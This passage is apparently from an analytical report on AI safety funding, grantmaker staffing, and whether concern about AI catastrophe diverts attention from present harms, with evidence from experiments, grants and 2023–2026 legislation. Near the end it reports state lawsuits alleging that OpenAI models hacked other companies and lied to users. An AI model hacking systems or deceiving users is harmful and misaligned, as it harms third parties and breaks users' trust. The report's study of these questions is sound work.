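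Publication trends are weak evidence that any competition has been mild. While safety was growing, ethics papers in Silva's count rose from 318 to 1,213, and from 4.6% to 6.0% of all papers. But ethics might have grown faster without safety, and its share at the machine learning and language conferences had slipped to 4.2% by 2025.

### Which people are hard to hire

AI safety has plenty of beginners. A review of hiring evidence from the spring of 2026 estimated that the field's research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people during the year, about twice McAleese's headcount for the whole field. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

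But the field has too few experienced people to supervise new researchers. Hiring managers said in interviews that they therefore looked for candidates who could already work independently. Research managers are especially hard to find. A funder who pays for ten more junior posts may get little from them unless someone can direct the work, and one good research manager could make all ten worthwhile.

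Policy groups want experienced political operators and people who understand both the technology and how government works. Candidates usually have to live in a capital such as Washington or Brussels, and some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance. Several governance fellowships admitted fewer people than they had room for. This evidence is thin because policy organisations publish little about their hiring, and the most detailed public survey dates from 2023.

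Senior operations staff, who run an organisation's finances, recruitment and administration, are scarce too. Many openings attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none have both the professional experience and the knowledge of AI safety that employers want. Lacking a head of operations can delay an organisation's hiring of researchers.

The evidence that founders are scarce is mostly anecdotal, and no incubator has published figures showing a lack of good candidates. Funders' behaviour does suggest a shortage. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving launched a call for founders in September 2026, listing organisations it wanted someone to start and offering anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A funder would have little reason to advertise like that if enough founders were already approaching it.

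All of this evidence comes from organisations concerned mainly with catastrophic risk. A group that audits hiring systems may face different shortages, or may simply lack money.

### Dollars per grantmaker

Manifund also estimates how many people each funder employs on AI safety, and the 13 estimates add up to 140 full-time equivalents. The $1.85 billion expected for 2026 comes to about $13 million per employee, or $10 million using the more cautious total of $1.4 billion.

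| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Employees | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | 3 | $83M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40M | 1 | $40M |
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000M | 75 | $13M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200M | 18 | $11M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64M | 10 | $6M |
| **All 13 funders** | **$1,852M** | **140** | **$13M** |

Many of the 140 are not grantmakers. Coefficient's 75 include a share of its operations and communications staff, and only 43 people work on its AI-focused teams, which works out to $23 million per person. The table counts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's ten employees, who mainly run the process, but leaves out the twelve part-time evaluators who recommend the grants. A former Coefficient grantmaker guessed in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time.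 On that estimate, each would be responsible for $31 million to $62 million this year.

Such ratios are a poor measure of workload, because a large grant doesn't take proportionally longer to check than a small one. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by the start of November, averaging about $7,000. The 88 grants that Coefficient has published so far for 2026 average $3.3 million. The ratios are also averages, so a funder can't use them to work out how much more money it would give out if it hired one more person.

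### Does money sit unspent for lack of staff?

Luke Muehlhauser, who makes grants for AI governance at Coefficient Giving, wrote in May 2026 that he expected a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, he argued, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient could not just hire the next candidate instead, because it often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned.

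Much of the work he had in mind goes well beyond reading applications. Coefficient's staff increasingly look for something the field lacks, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies, then find a founder and help set up the organisation. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering a proposal, and Coefficient had already closed one open call to free up time for it.

Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to stress their importance. But the former Coefficient grantmaker described the same problem from experience, saying that proposals that probably deserved money had been rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them.

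The writer Scott Alexander, who has served as a part-time evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, couldn't see why Coefficient needed more staff to spend its money if good opportunities were easy to name. He listed five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use immediately: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He offered these as quick examples, without having studied their budgets.

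Alexander compared Coefficient with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings in people who know the field, gives them a month or two to investigate, and moves millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and ought to stop. He could not see how it could all be true that the fund did good, Coefficient was desperate for grantmakers and these organisations still lacked money.

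Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five by name, but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap:

- It wants a wider range of donors, and money from anyone other than Coefficient is harder to find.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard for a grant.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
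- It is waiting for Coefficient to review its funding, and nobody is free to do so.

Only the last two are shortages of staff. A larger team at Coefficient would not help an organisation that wants other donors. Where the limit is the standard for grants, Coefficient has the money but has decided that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere or later, so more staff would help only if they found something better to fund.

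Muehlhauser also addressed the comparison with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund mostly responds to applications, whereas he expected most of his team's new staff time to go into strategy and creating organisations. Both men can be right. Alexander's five organisations would take $50 million in total, about 5% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. Coefficient could pay that quickly and still lack the people to build new organisations.

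The part-time model has also had problems. Manifund reports that the chief executive of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds blamed the 2026 process for delaying decisions and preventing some recommended applications from going ahead. The fund still recommended 115 grants in that round, so a dozen part-time evaluators can direct a substantial sum.

Small grantmakers can run out of money before they run out of good applications. Manifund describes a new initiative, grantmaking.ai, that had $1 million to give away and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered 33.

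Events since May suggest that a lack of staff slows Coefficient down but does not limit how much it can spend. Its large commitments in August support this, though a single very large grant can make up much of a month's total. In September it handed its career grants programme to BlueDot, along with money to support it. By mid-October it was advertising no vacancies, which could mean that it had found the people it wanted or that it had no managers free to supervise more. Muehlhauser had warned that his team could take on only a limited number of beginners at a time.

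Other funders are still looking for staff. By November, the OpenAI Foundation had named only three people in its AI resilience programme and was advertising for someone to lead grants on model safety. In July it had hired Michael Belinsky, who ran the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences. Manifund found that by November Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced any awards from its three 2026 calls for safety research.

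## Whether concern about catastrophe takes attention from present harms

The distraction argument is the claim that concern about AI catastrophe takes attention and resources away from the harms AI causes now. Crawford's 2016 article was an early example, and the argument spread widely in 2023. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading researchers in signing a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. If the argument is correct, funding publicity about catastrophic risk somewhat sets back work on present harms, and funders should take that into account when deciding on such grants.

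### Who makes the argument, and what it assumes

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, said in June 2023 that people were using a "ghost story" about AI to "hijack attention" from the problem that regulation needs to solve. Whittaker also told Context, a news site, that the technology industry risked having too much influence over regulation, and that meaningful rules would come from the people most at risk of harm. The researcher Deborah Raji said the same month that a "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from tractable problems they could start on immediately. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

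An editorial in *Nature*, described in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, gave two reasons for concern about talk of AI doomsday. The first is that it helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation about AI's risks while other communities are left out.

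Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how algorithms affect people's rights. They say that work on accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they think this breaks down when people compare risks by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Someone who counts a trillion future lives, for example, would value a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction at a million lives, and few present harms could count for as much. Dignity and autonomy hardly fit into such a calculation. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp add that a focus on superintelligence suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current business.

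The objection to expected value applies mainly to people who give future generations full weight. Someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today would value the same cut in risk at about 8,000 lives, which many present harms could match.

AlgorithmWatch's evidence that resources have moved away from present harms is weaker. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also describe an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that people worried about catastrophe have money and access, but not that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have paid for accountability work or that Heinrich neglected present harms.

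Critics still argue that concern about catastrophe takes attention from present harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that fear of extinction diverts policy attention and funding towards rules that nobody can design until the feared AI exists. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) claims that debate about AI escaping human control pushes aside questions about who owns data and who gets the economic gains.

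These critics disagree about who benefits from the distraction, but they all need three premises:

- Attention is finite.
- Concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms draw on the same supply of it.
- When present harms lose attention, they also lose money, staff or legislation.

Few people dispute that attention is finite. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023 that a whole society can fix on one subject because people take cues from each other about what to attend to. But this doesn't show that the attention given to catastrophe was taken from present harms. People who started reading about extinction in 2023 might otherwise have read about nuclear war, or about nothing related to risk. Worry about one danger from AI might also make them more curious about the others. Roytburg and Miller count the distraction argument among the main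 obstacles to cooperation between safety and ethics researchers, but they chose not to judge whether it is correct.

### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 from the United States.

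In each experiment, one group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. Each of these groups read five headlines with their opening passages, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

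Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the experiments, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome (capability), how likely it was within ten years (likelihood) and how much it would matter if it happened (impact). The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third.

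If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should lower ratings of immediate risks. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
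| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, because with enough tests, some differences will look large by chance. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the only significant result is an increase in concern.

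The fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact comes very close to the threshold and is the only result that fits the distraction argument. The third experiment did not replicate it. Its estimate was +0.11 (unadjusted p = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely in that sample. But the experiments differed. Half the participants in the second were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas participants in the third rated them all.

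Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that concern about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

Five headlines are also not much exposure. By 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction risk from AI. If that coverage had already reduced concern about bias, it would have done so in every group, so the experiments could detect only the effect of reading a little more.

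Another limitation of ratings is that they don't force participants to choose between risks. Someone can give both bias and extinction 9 out of 10. The first two experiments also asked for rankings, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of distraction on the ratings. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each had to pick the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, while disinformation got 22.1% and dangerous capabilities 21.6%. These experts were clearly still worried about risks other than catastrophe, although nobody knows what they would have picked without the extinction debate.

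### From opinions to institutions

An institution can neglect a problem even if everyone in it stays worried about it. Suppose a committee chair rates their concern about hiring bias at 8 out of 10 in surveys before and after a briefing on superintelligence. If the chair then uses the committee's last free day of the session for superintelligence, the hearing on bias won't take place, and the surveys won't show this neglect.

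In reply to Hoes and Gilardi, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals, but say that institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions. Buolamwini's complaint was about these things. A survey of the public can't show where a foundation would otherwise have sent its money or which job an expert would have taken.

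A narrow definition of "AI safety" could also divert money and attention from present harms, even if funders cared about those harms as much as before. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would follow if the term came to mean only the prevention of catastrophe from future systems. Projects on present harms would automatically get lower priority, and experts on those harms would have no place in political discussions of safety. If a government's AI safety fund adopted this definition, a bias-audit group could apply only by arguing that its audits made catastrophe less likely, however much good they did for job applicants.

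Narayanan, a prominent critic and co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, no longer thinks that diversion has happened at either level. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) responded to the extinction statement by arguing that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper was later published, Narayanan admitted having been wrong about distraction. Mowshowitz quotes the admission in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

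Narayanan had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out, so the experiments were not the reason. He distinguished the opinions of individuals from the influence of advocacy coalitions on policy. On coalitions, he thought the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other since the Biden administration's executive order on AI in October 2023, although they were generally unwilling to work together. This judgement is more interesting from a former opponent than from a safety advocate, but it isn't a measurement.

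### Searches, followers, grants and policy in 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who leaned towards the catastrophic-risk camp looked beyond people's stated opinions for signs that concern about catastrophe was diverting attention from present harms. They compared the months before and after catastrophic risk became prominent that spring.

One statistical analysis used Google search data since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, including present harms and the people and organisations that work on them. It controlled for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14 topics, the 95% interval for the effect included zero. For each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, searches for Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3.

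The clearest sign of distraction was for copyright, with an estimated effect of −0.3 standard deviations (interval −0.44 to −0.10). This is modest, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. The estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, at −0.1. Yet actual searches for both topics rose after the spring of 2023, by 1.3 standard deviations for copyright and 1.0 for AI ethics, so if existential risk did draw interest away from them, other influences outweighed that effect.

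The model's main weakness is its assumption that, apart from general interest in AI, nothing affects interest in both existential risk and the other topic. News events could break this assumption. If a copyright lawsuit drew searches in one month and the extinction statement drew them in another, the estimate could come out negative even though neither story affected the other. The model also produced a small negative effect, −0.1, for Paul Christiano, whose work is about catastrophic risk. The researcher considered the whole exercise weak evidence.

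Critics of the extinction debate also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender. The debate seems to have given its critics a larger audience, but someone who follows Bender for arguments against extinction talk may learn little about present harms, such as those from hiring systems.

The grants are closer to what Buolamwini was worried about. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave a further $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also focuses on present harms, rose from about $333,000 a year in a 2021 grant to $550,000 a year in an August 2023 grant. The 2023 grants came about three months after the extinction statement, and foundations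 can take months to decide, so they may reflect earlier priorities. Foundations have since committed much larger sums to present harms through Humanity AI, which is better evidence that this funding continued.

The policy record was mixed. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". But at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said before the summit that existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms. This division of labour is sensible if those processes get enough time and money, but otherwise it diverts attention from present harms.

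The researcher has since concluded that this dispute matters less than the underlying one about how likely and severe each risk is. A shift of attention towards extinction risk would seem like a correction to someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility within a decade, and a waste to someone who thinks it is a fantasy. Evidence that attention had shifted would not bring them any closer to agreement.

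### Whether each step of the argument holds

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyzed the argument more formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Their version starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

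- More hype and investment. Funding for generative AI had nearly octupled in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. They added that new investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk.
- Technology executives dominating policy debates while calling for self-regulation. Executives are prominent, but academics and civil society figures also signed the extinction statement. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have long had influence too, and they usually used it to play risks down.
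- Companies steering discussion towards future risks. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies do this consistently. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, for example, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.
- Politicians concentrating on future AI. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

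The other premise is that these effects, if they exist, distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues replied that attention isn't always zero-sum, since rules for today's systems may also reduce the danger from later ones. They allowed for some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might work to remove prejudice and abuse from training data, while someone worried about extinction might expect this to achieve nothing. Overall, they judged the argument largely unsupported.

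Swoboda and colleagues make their strongest case on causation. Critics often point out that investment, lobbying and talk of extinction rose together, but ChatGPT could explain all three. Swoboda and colleagues offer several such alternative explanations without testing how much each one explains. Their claim that attention to present harms held up also relies on the 2023 check of searches and grants, so their paper and that check can't count as independent evidence. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.

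Their version also leaves out the simplest way diversion could happen. A foundation with a fixed technology budget might, rightly or wrongly, replace a programme on algorithmic bias with one on deceptive models. This requires no hype or lobbying, so refuting the claims about executives and politicians does not rule it out. But there is evidence that the two agendas are mostly funded by different foundations and that few of their specialists write papers together, which makes this kind of diversion less likely to be happening on a large scale.

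### Whether present harms crowd out catastrophic risk

Mowshowitz argued the reverse, that concerns about AI ethics have made the word "safety" so unpopular with the US administration and many people in Congress that it is hard to get a hearing for existential risk. He said that these officials are willing to discuss extinction once someone has the chance to explain it. His argument is about reputation, so it could be true even if attention were unlimited, but he gave no data for it.

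He also thought Hoes and Gilardi's results showed that information about existential risk clearly increased concern about immediate harms. The increase was significant only in the first experiment, so "clearly" is too strong. A commenter on the essay pointed out that worry about present harms might still reduce worry about catastrophe, even if the reverse isn't true.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could help to settle whether reading about immediate harms reduces concern about existential risks, because one group read only about the former but rated both. Their paper concentrates on the opposite effect, but their data are public, so another researcher could run the comparison. It would still test only individual opinions.

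The funding figures give little support to the reverse claim, that concern about present harms takes resources from work on catastrophic risk. Funders concerned mainly with catastrophic risk commit far more money than the foundations that support work on present harms. It is more plausible that work on catastrophic risk has lost a few skilled people or some legislative time to present harms.

Campaigners may also change subjects on their own. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) observes that messages about existential risk have not led to sustained public action. It suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. If so, the distraction argument exaggerates how much public energy talk of extinction could have absorbed.

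People worried about catastrophe also have a reason to campaign on present harms, because the public may be easier to reach on those issues. Whether this helps reduce catastrophic risk depends on what the campaign wins. Suppose a group campaigns about chatbots that harm teenagers. A law requiring age checks would do almost nothing about catastrophic risk, but a law requiring independent tests before release could help with both problems if the tests were extended to cover dangerous capabilities.

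### What would show diversion between institutions

Institutions' complete budgets would be the best place to start looking for evidence that concern about catastrophe diverts money from present harms. Suppose a foundation spends $6 million a year on present harms and $4 million on broadband access, then opens a $3 million programme on catastrophic risk without raising its total. If it cuts broadband to $1 million, work on present harms has lost no money. If it cuts present harms to $3 million, diversion is a plausible explanation, but the foundation might have planned that cut anyway.

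If a foundation cuts its spending on present harms after taking up catastrophic risk, the new concern may have caused the cut, or funders may have lost interest in present harms generally. Comparing the foundation with similar ones that never took up catastrophic risk would help to separate these explanations. If their spending on present harms held steady over the same years, a general loss of interest couldn't explain the cut. Internal records would be better evidence, especially lists of the applications that the foundation would have approved with slightly more money. The OpenAI Foundation, which funds both kinds of work, would be a good test once it publishes its grants.

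To test whether AI safety grants draw experts away from fairness research, researchers could compare university departments that narrowly won a large safety grant with departments that narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar apart from the money. If the winners hired fewer people in fairness research, or their existing staff moved out of it, the grant probably drew experts away from that field. If fairness research stayed level and the new safety staff came from physics or industry, the grant did not have that effect.

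Government offices could record how many staff hours they spend on present harms and on catastrophic risk, although hours saved on one may go to something unrelated to AI. The effect of how agencies define AI safety is easier to study, because calls for proposals are usually public. Anyone could check whether agencies that once accepted work on discrimination as AI safety research have since excluded it, and whether those applicants found money elsewhere.

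## Political attention: what lawmakers take up and who pays for advocacy

More money can't lengthen a legislature's session, and a handful of leaders decide which bills get a vote. Few committee staff are available to draft bills and negotiate over them. Donors can't enlarge a committee, though they can pay for an occasional fellow in a senator's office. Without records of staff hours, the best evidence of how governments divide their attention is what they have taken up and dropped.

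Dozens of AI bills were before the US Congress in mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican whip John Barrasso didn't expect a vote on AI, citing a tight timeline and other priorities (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). A researcher's resignation from Anthropic over extinction risk had gone viral that September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

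Political opposition was an obstacle as well as lack of time. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a bill stalled for lack of time or lack of agreement, because leaders rarely schedule floor time for a bill that might fail.

Officials' expertise is another limit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) to pass an assessment. It concluded that the requirement would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Hiring people to enforce such a requirement takes much longer than voting for it.

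Events can increase political attention faster than money can. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. Three months later, two members of Congress turned the core of a long discussion draft into a bill in seven weeks, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject.

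### Institutes and summits

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to a later report in The Independent. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). It would instead concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

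Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*), and the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards*, 2025). The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replied in a statement to the UK Parliament that bias had never been the focus of the institute's work and that his department was dealing with it.

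The institute's remit no longer included bias, but fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms, gained a dedicated team. The government had therefore chosen among present harms as well as between the two agendas, and it favoured the harms that police and security services already handled. Whether the change reduced work on bias depends on how much the institute had been doing and how much the department did afterwards. Kyle's statement gives no staff numbers for either.

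The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. That week the Senate Commerce Committee was rewriting a plan for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation so that states would have to comply to receive certain broadband funds. A moratorium that broad would have threatened state laws on both chatbots and catastrophic risk.

CAISI remained connected with catastrophic risk after "safety" was dropped from its name. A draft federal law in June 2026 would have made the centre permanent and had its director oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Another bill, described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors without human help, and neither task involves hiring bias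 or companion apps.

Governments met in Britain in 2023 for an "AI Safety Summit" and in Paris in February 2025 for an "AI Action Summit". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a shift at these meetings from safety and governance to sovereignty, investment and adoption. People worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination both lost political attention, but not to each other. For much of 2025, they competed for it mainly with people who wanted to build and sell more AI.

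### State laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate frontier models, mainly through transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). When its governor signed SB 315 in July, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits, which will start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

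These laws require less of companies than SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. Lawmakers accepted weaker bills in exchange for a better chance of passing them. Even a modest law takes up officials' time after it passes. Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

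The frontier laws do little about present harms because of how they define catastrophe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that in California and New York, the deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident. Hiring software that wrongly rejects 100,000 people wouldn't qualify, and neither would a chatbot that contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations.

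But there is little sign that these laws displaced others. Two weeks after signing SB 53 in 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors to take breaks. Congress has gone further on present harms than on frontier risk. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but no frontier safety bill has become federal law. Agreement was probably easier on deepfakes because they have identifiable victims and the remedy is narrow.

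### Lawsuits that combine the agendas

On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

The states accuse OpenAI of harming children and also of creating rogue models that hacked other companies and lied to users. Idaho warns in its complaint of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Some of the states want limits on self-improving models unless the models can be shown to align with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Florida, which sued in June, has asked for an order barring OpenAI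 from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. California sued in November over deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

These cases come closest to serving both agendas with the same work. An attorney general can sue without taking up a legislature's time, and the claim that OpenAI misled people about safety testing applies both to teenagers' conversations and to rogue agents. The allegations about catastrophic risk may do worse in court, though, because a threat to civilisation is much harder to prove than a death that a family can testify about. If judges dismiss those claims, or the states drop them to get a settlement,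 the suits will mainly address present harms.

Legal claims by states can bring large gains. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures after nearly every state had brought claims against it. The OpenAI cases involve far fewer states so far.

### The federal bills

The federal proposals of mid-2026 came closer to advancing one agenda while setting back the other. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that would have made CAISI permanent, combined rules for frontier developers with provisions on fraud, whistleblowers and AI education. Its sponsors then introduced the frontier rules separately as the FRONTIER Act. A narrower bill can move through Congress faster, but the fraud provisions now had to pass in a different bill.

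Most of the dispute was about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The Great American AI Act would have left state laws on companion chatbots alone, according to DLA Piper, but it could have overridden the three state laws on frontier models. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework proposed for frontier safety but judged it harmful on balance because of the preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also objected, in an article carried by ArcaMax, that existing state laws did far more for child safety and consumer protection than the draft would.

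The FRONTIER Act raised a more direct conflict. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that a clause meant to override catastrophic-risk laws was drafted so loosely that it could also override protections for patients and consumers. State laws would also lose their force at once, while the private inspection system meant to replace them would take years to set up. The Foundation for American Innovation, however, thought the bill generally preserved state authority over how people deploy and use AI. If the critics were right, the bill would have weakened protection against present harms in order to regulate catastrophic risk.

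By December that conflict had largely disappeared. None of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a remarkable political shift. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
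| Lead sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Compliance with government safety standards |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act would also allow CAISI to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). All three bills mainly serve the catastrophic-risk agenda. The SAFE AI Act could also help with some smaller harms, since it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking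 into a small company's network.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after passage, and none of the bills is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. The White House has set AI developers a deadline of 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It could do this without using floor time in Congress, but a later president could drop the policy just as quickly.

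Some lawmakers work on both agendas. Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, also introduced a bill with the Republican John Curtis to protect children from chatbots (Office of Sen. John Curtis' *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*). His staff have to split their time between the two, but a senator who already knows how chatbots work may need less briefing on frontier models.

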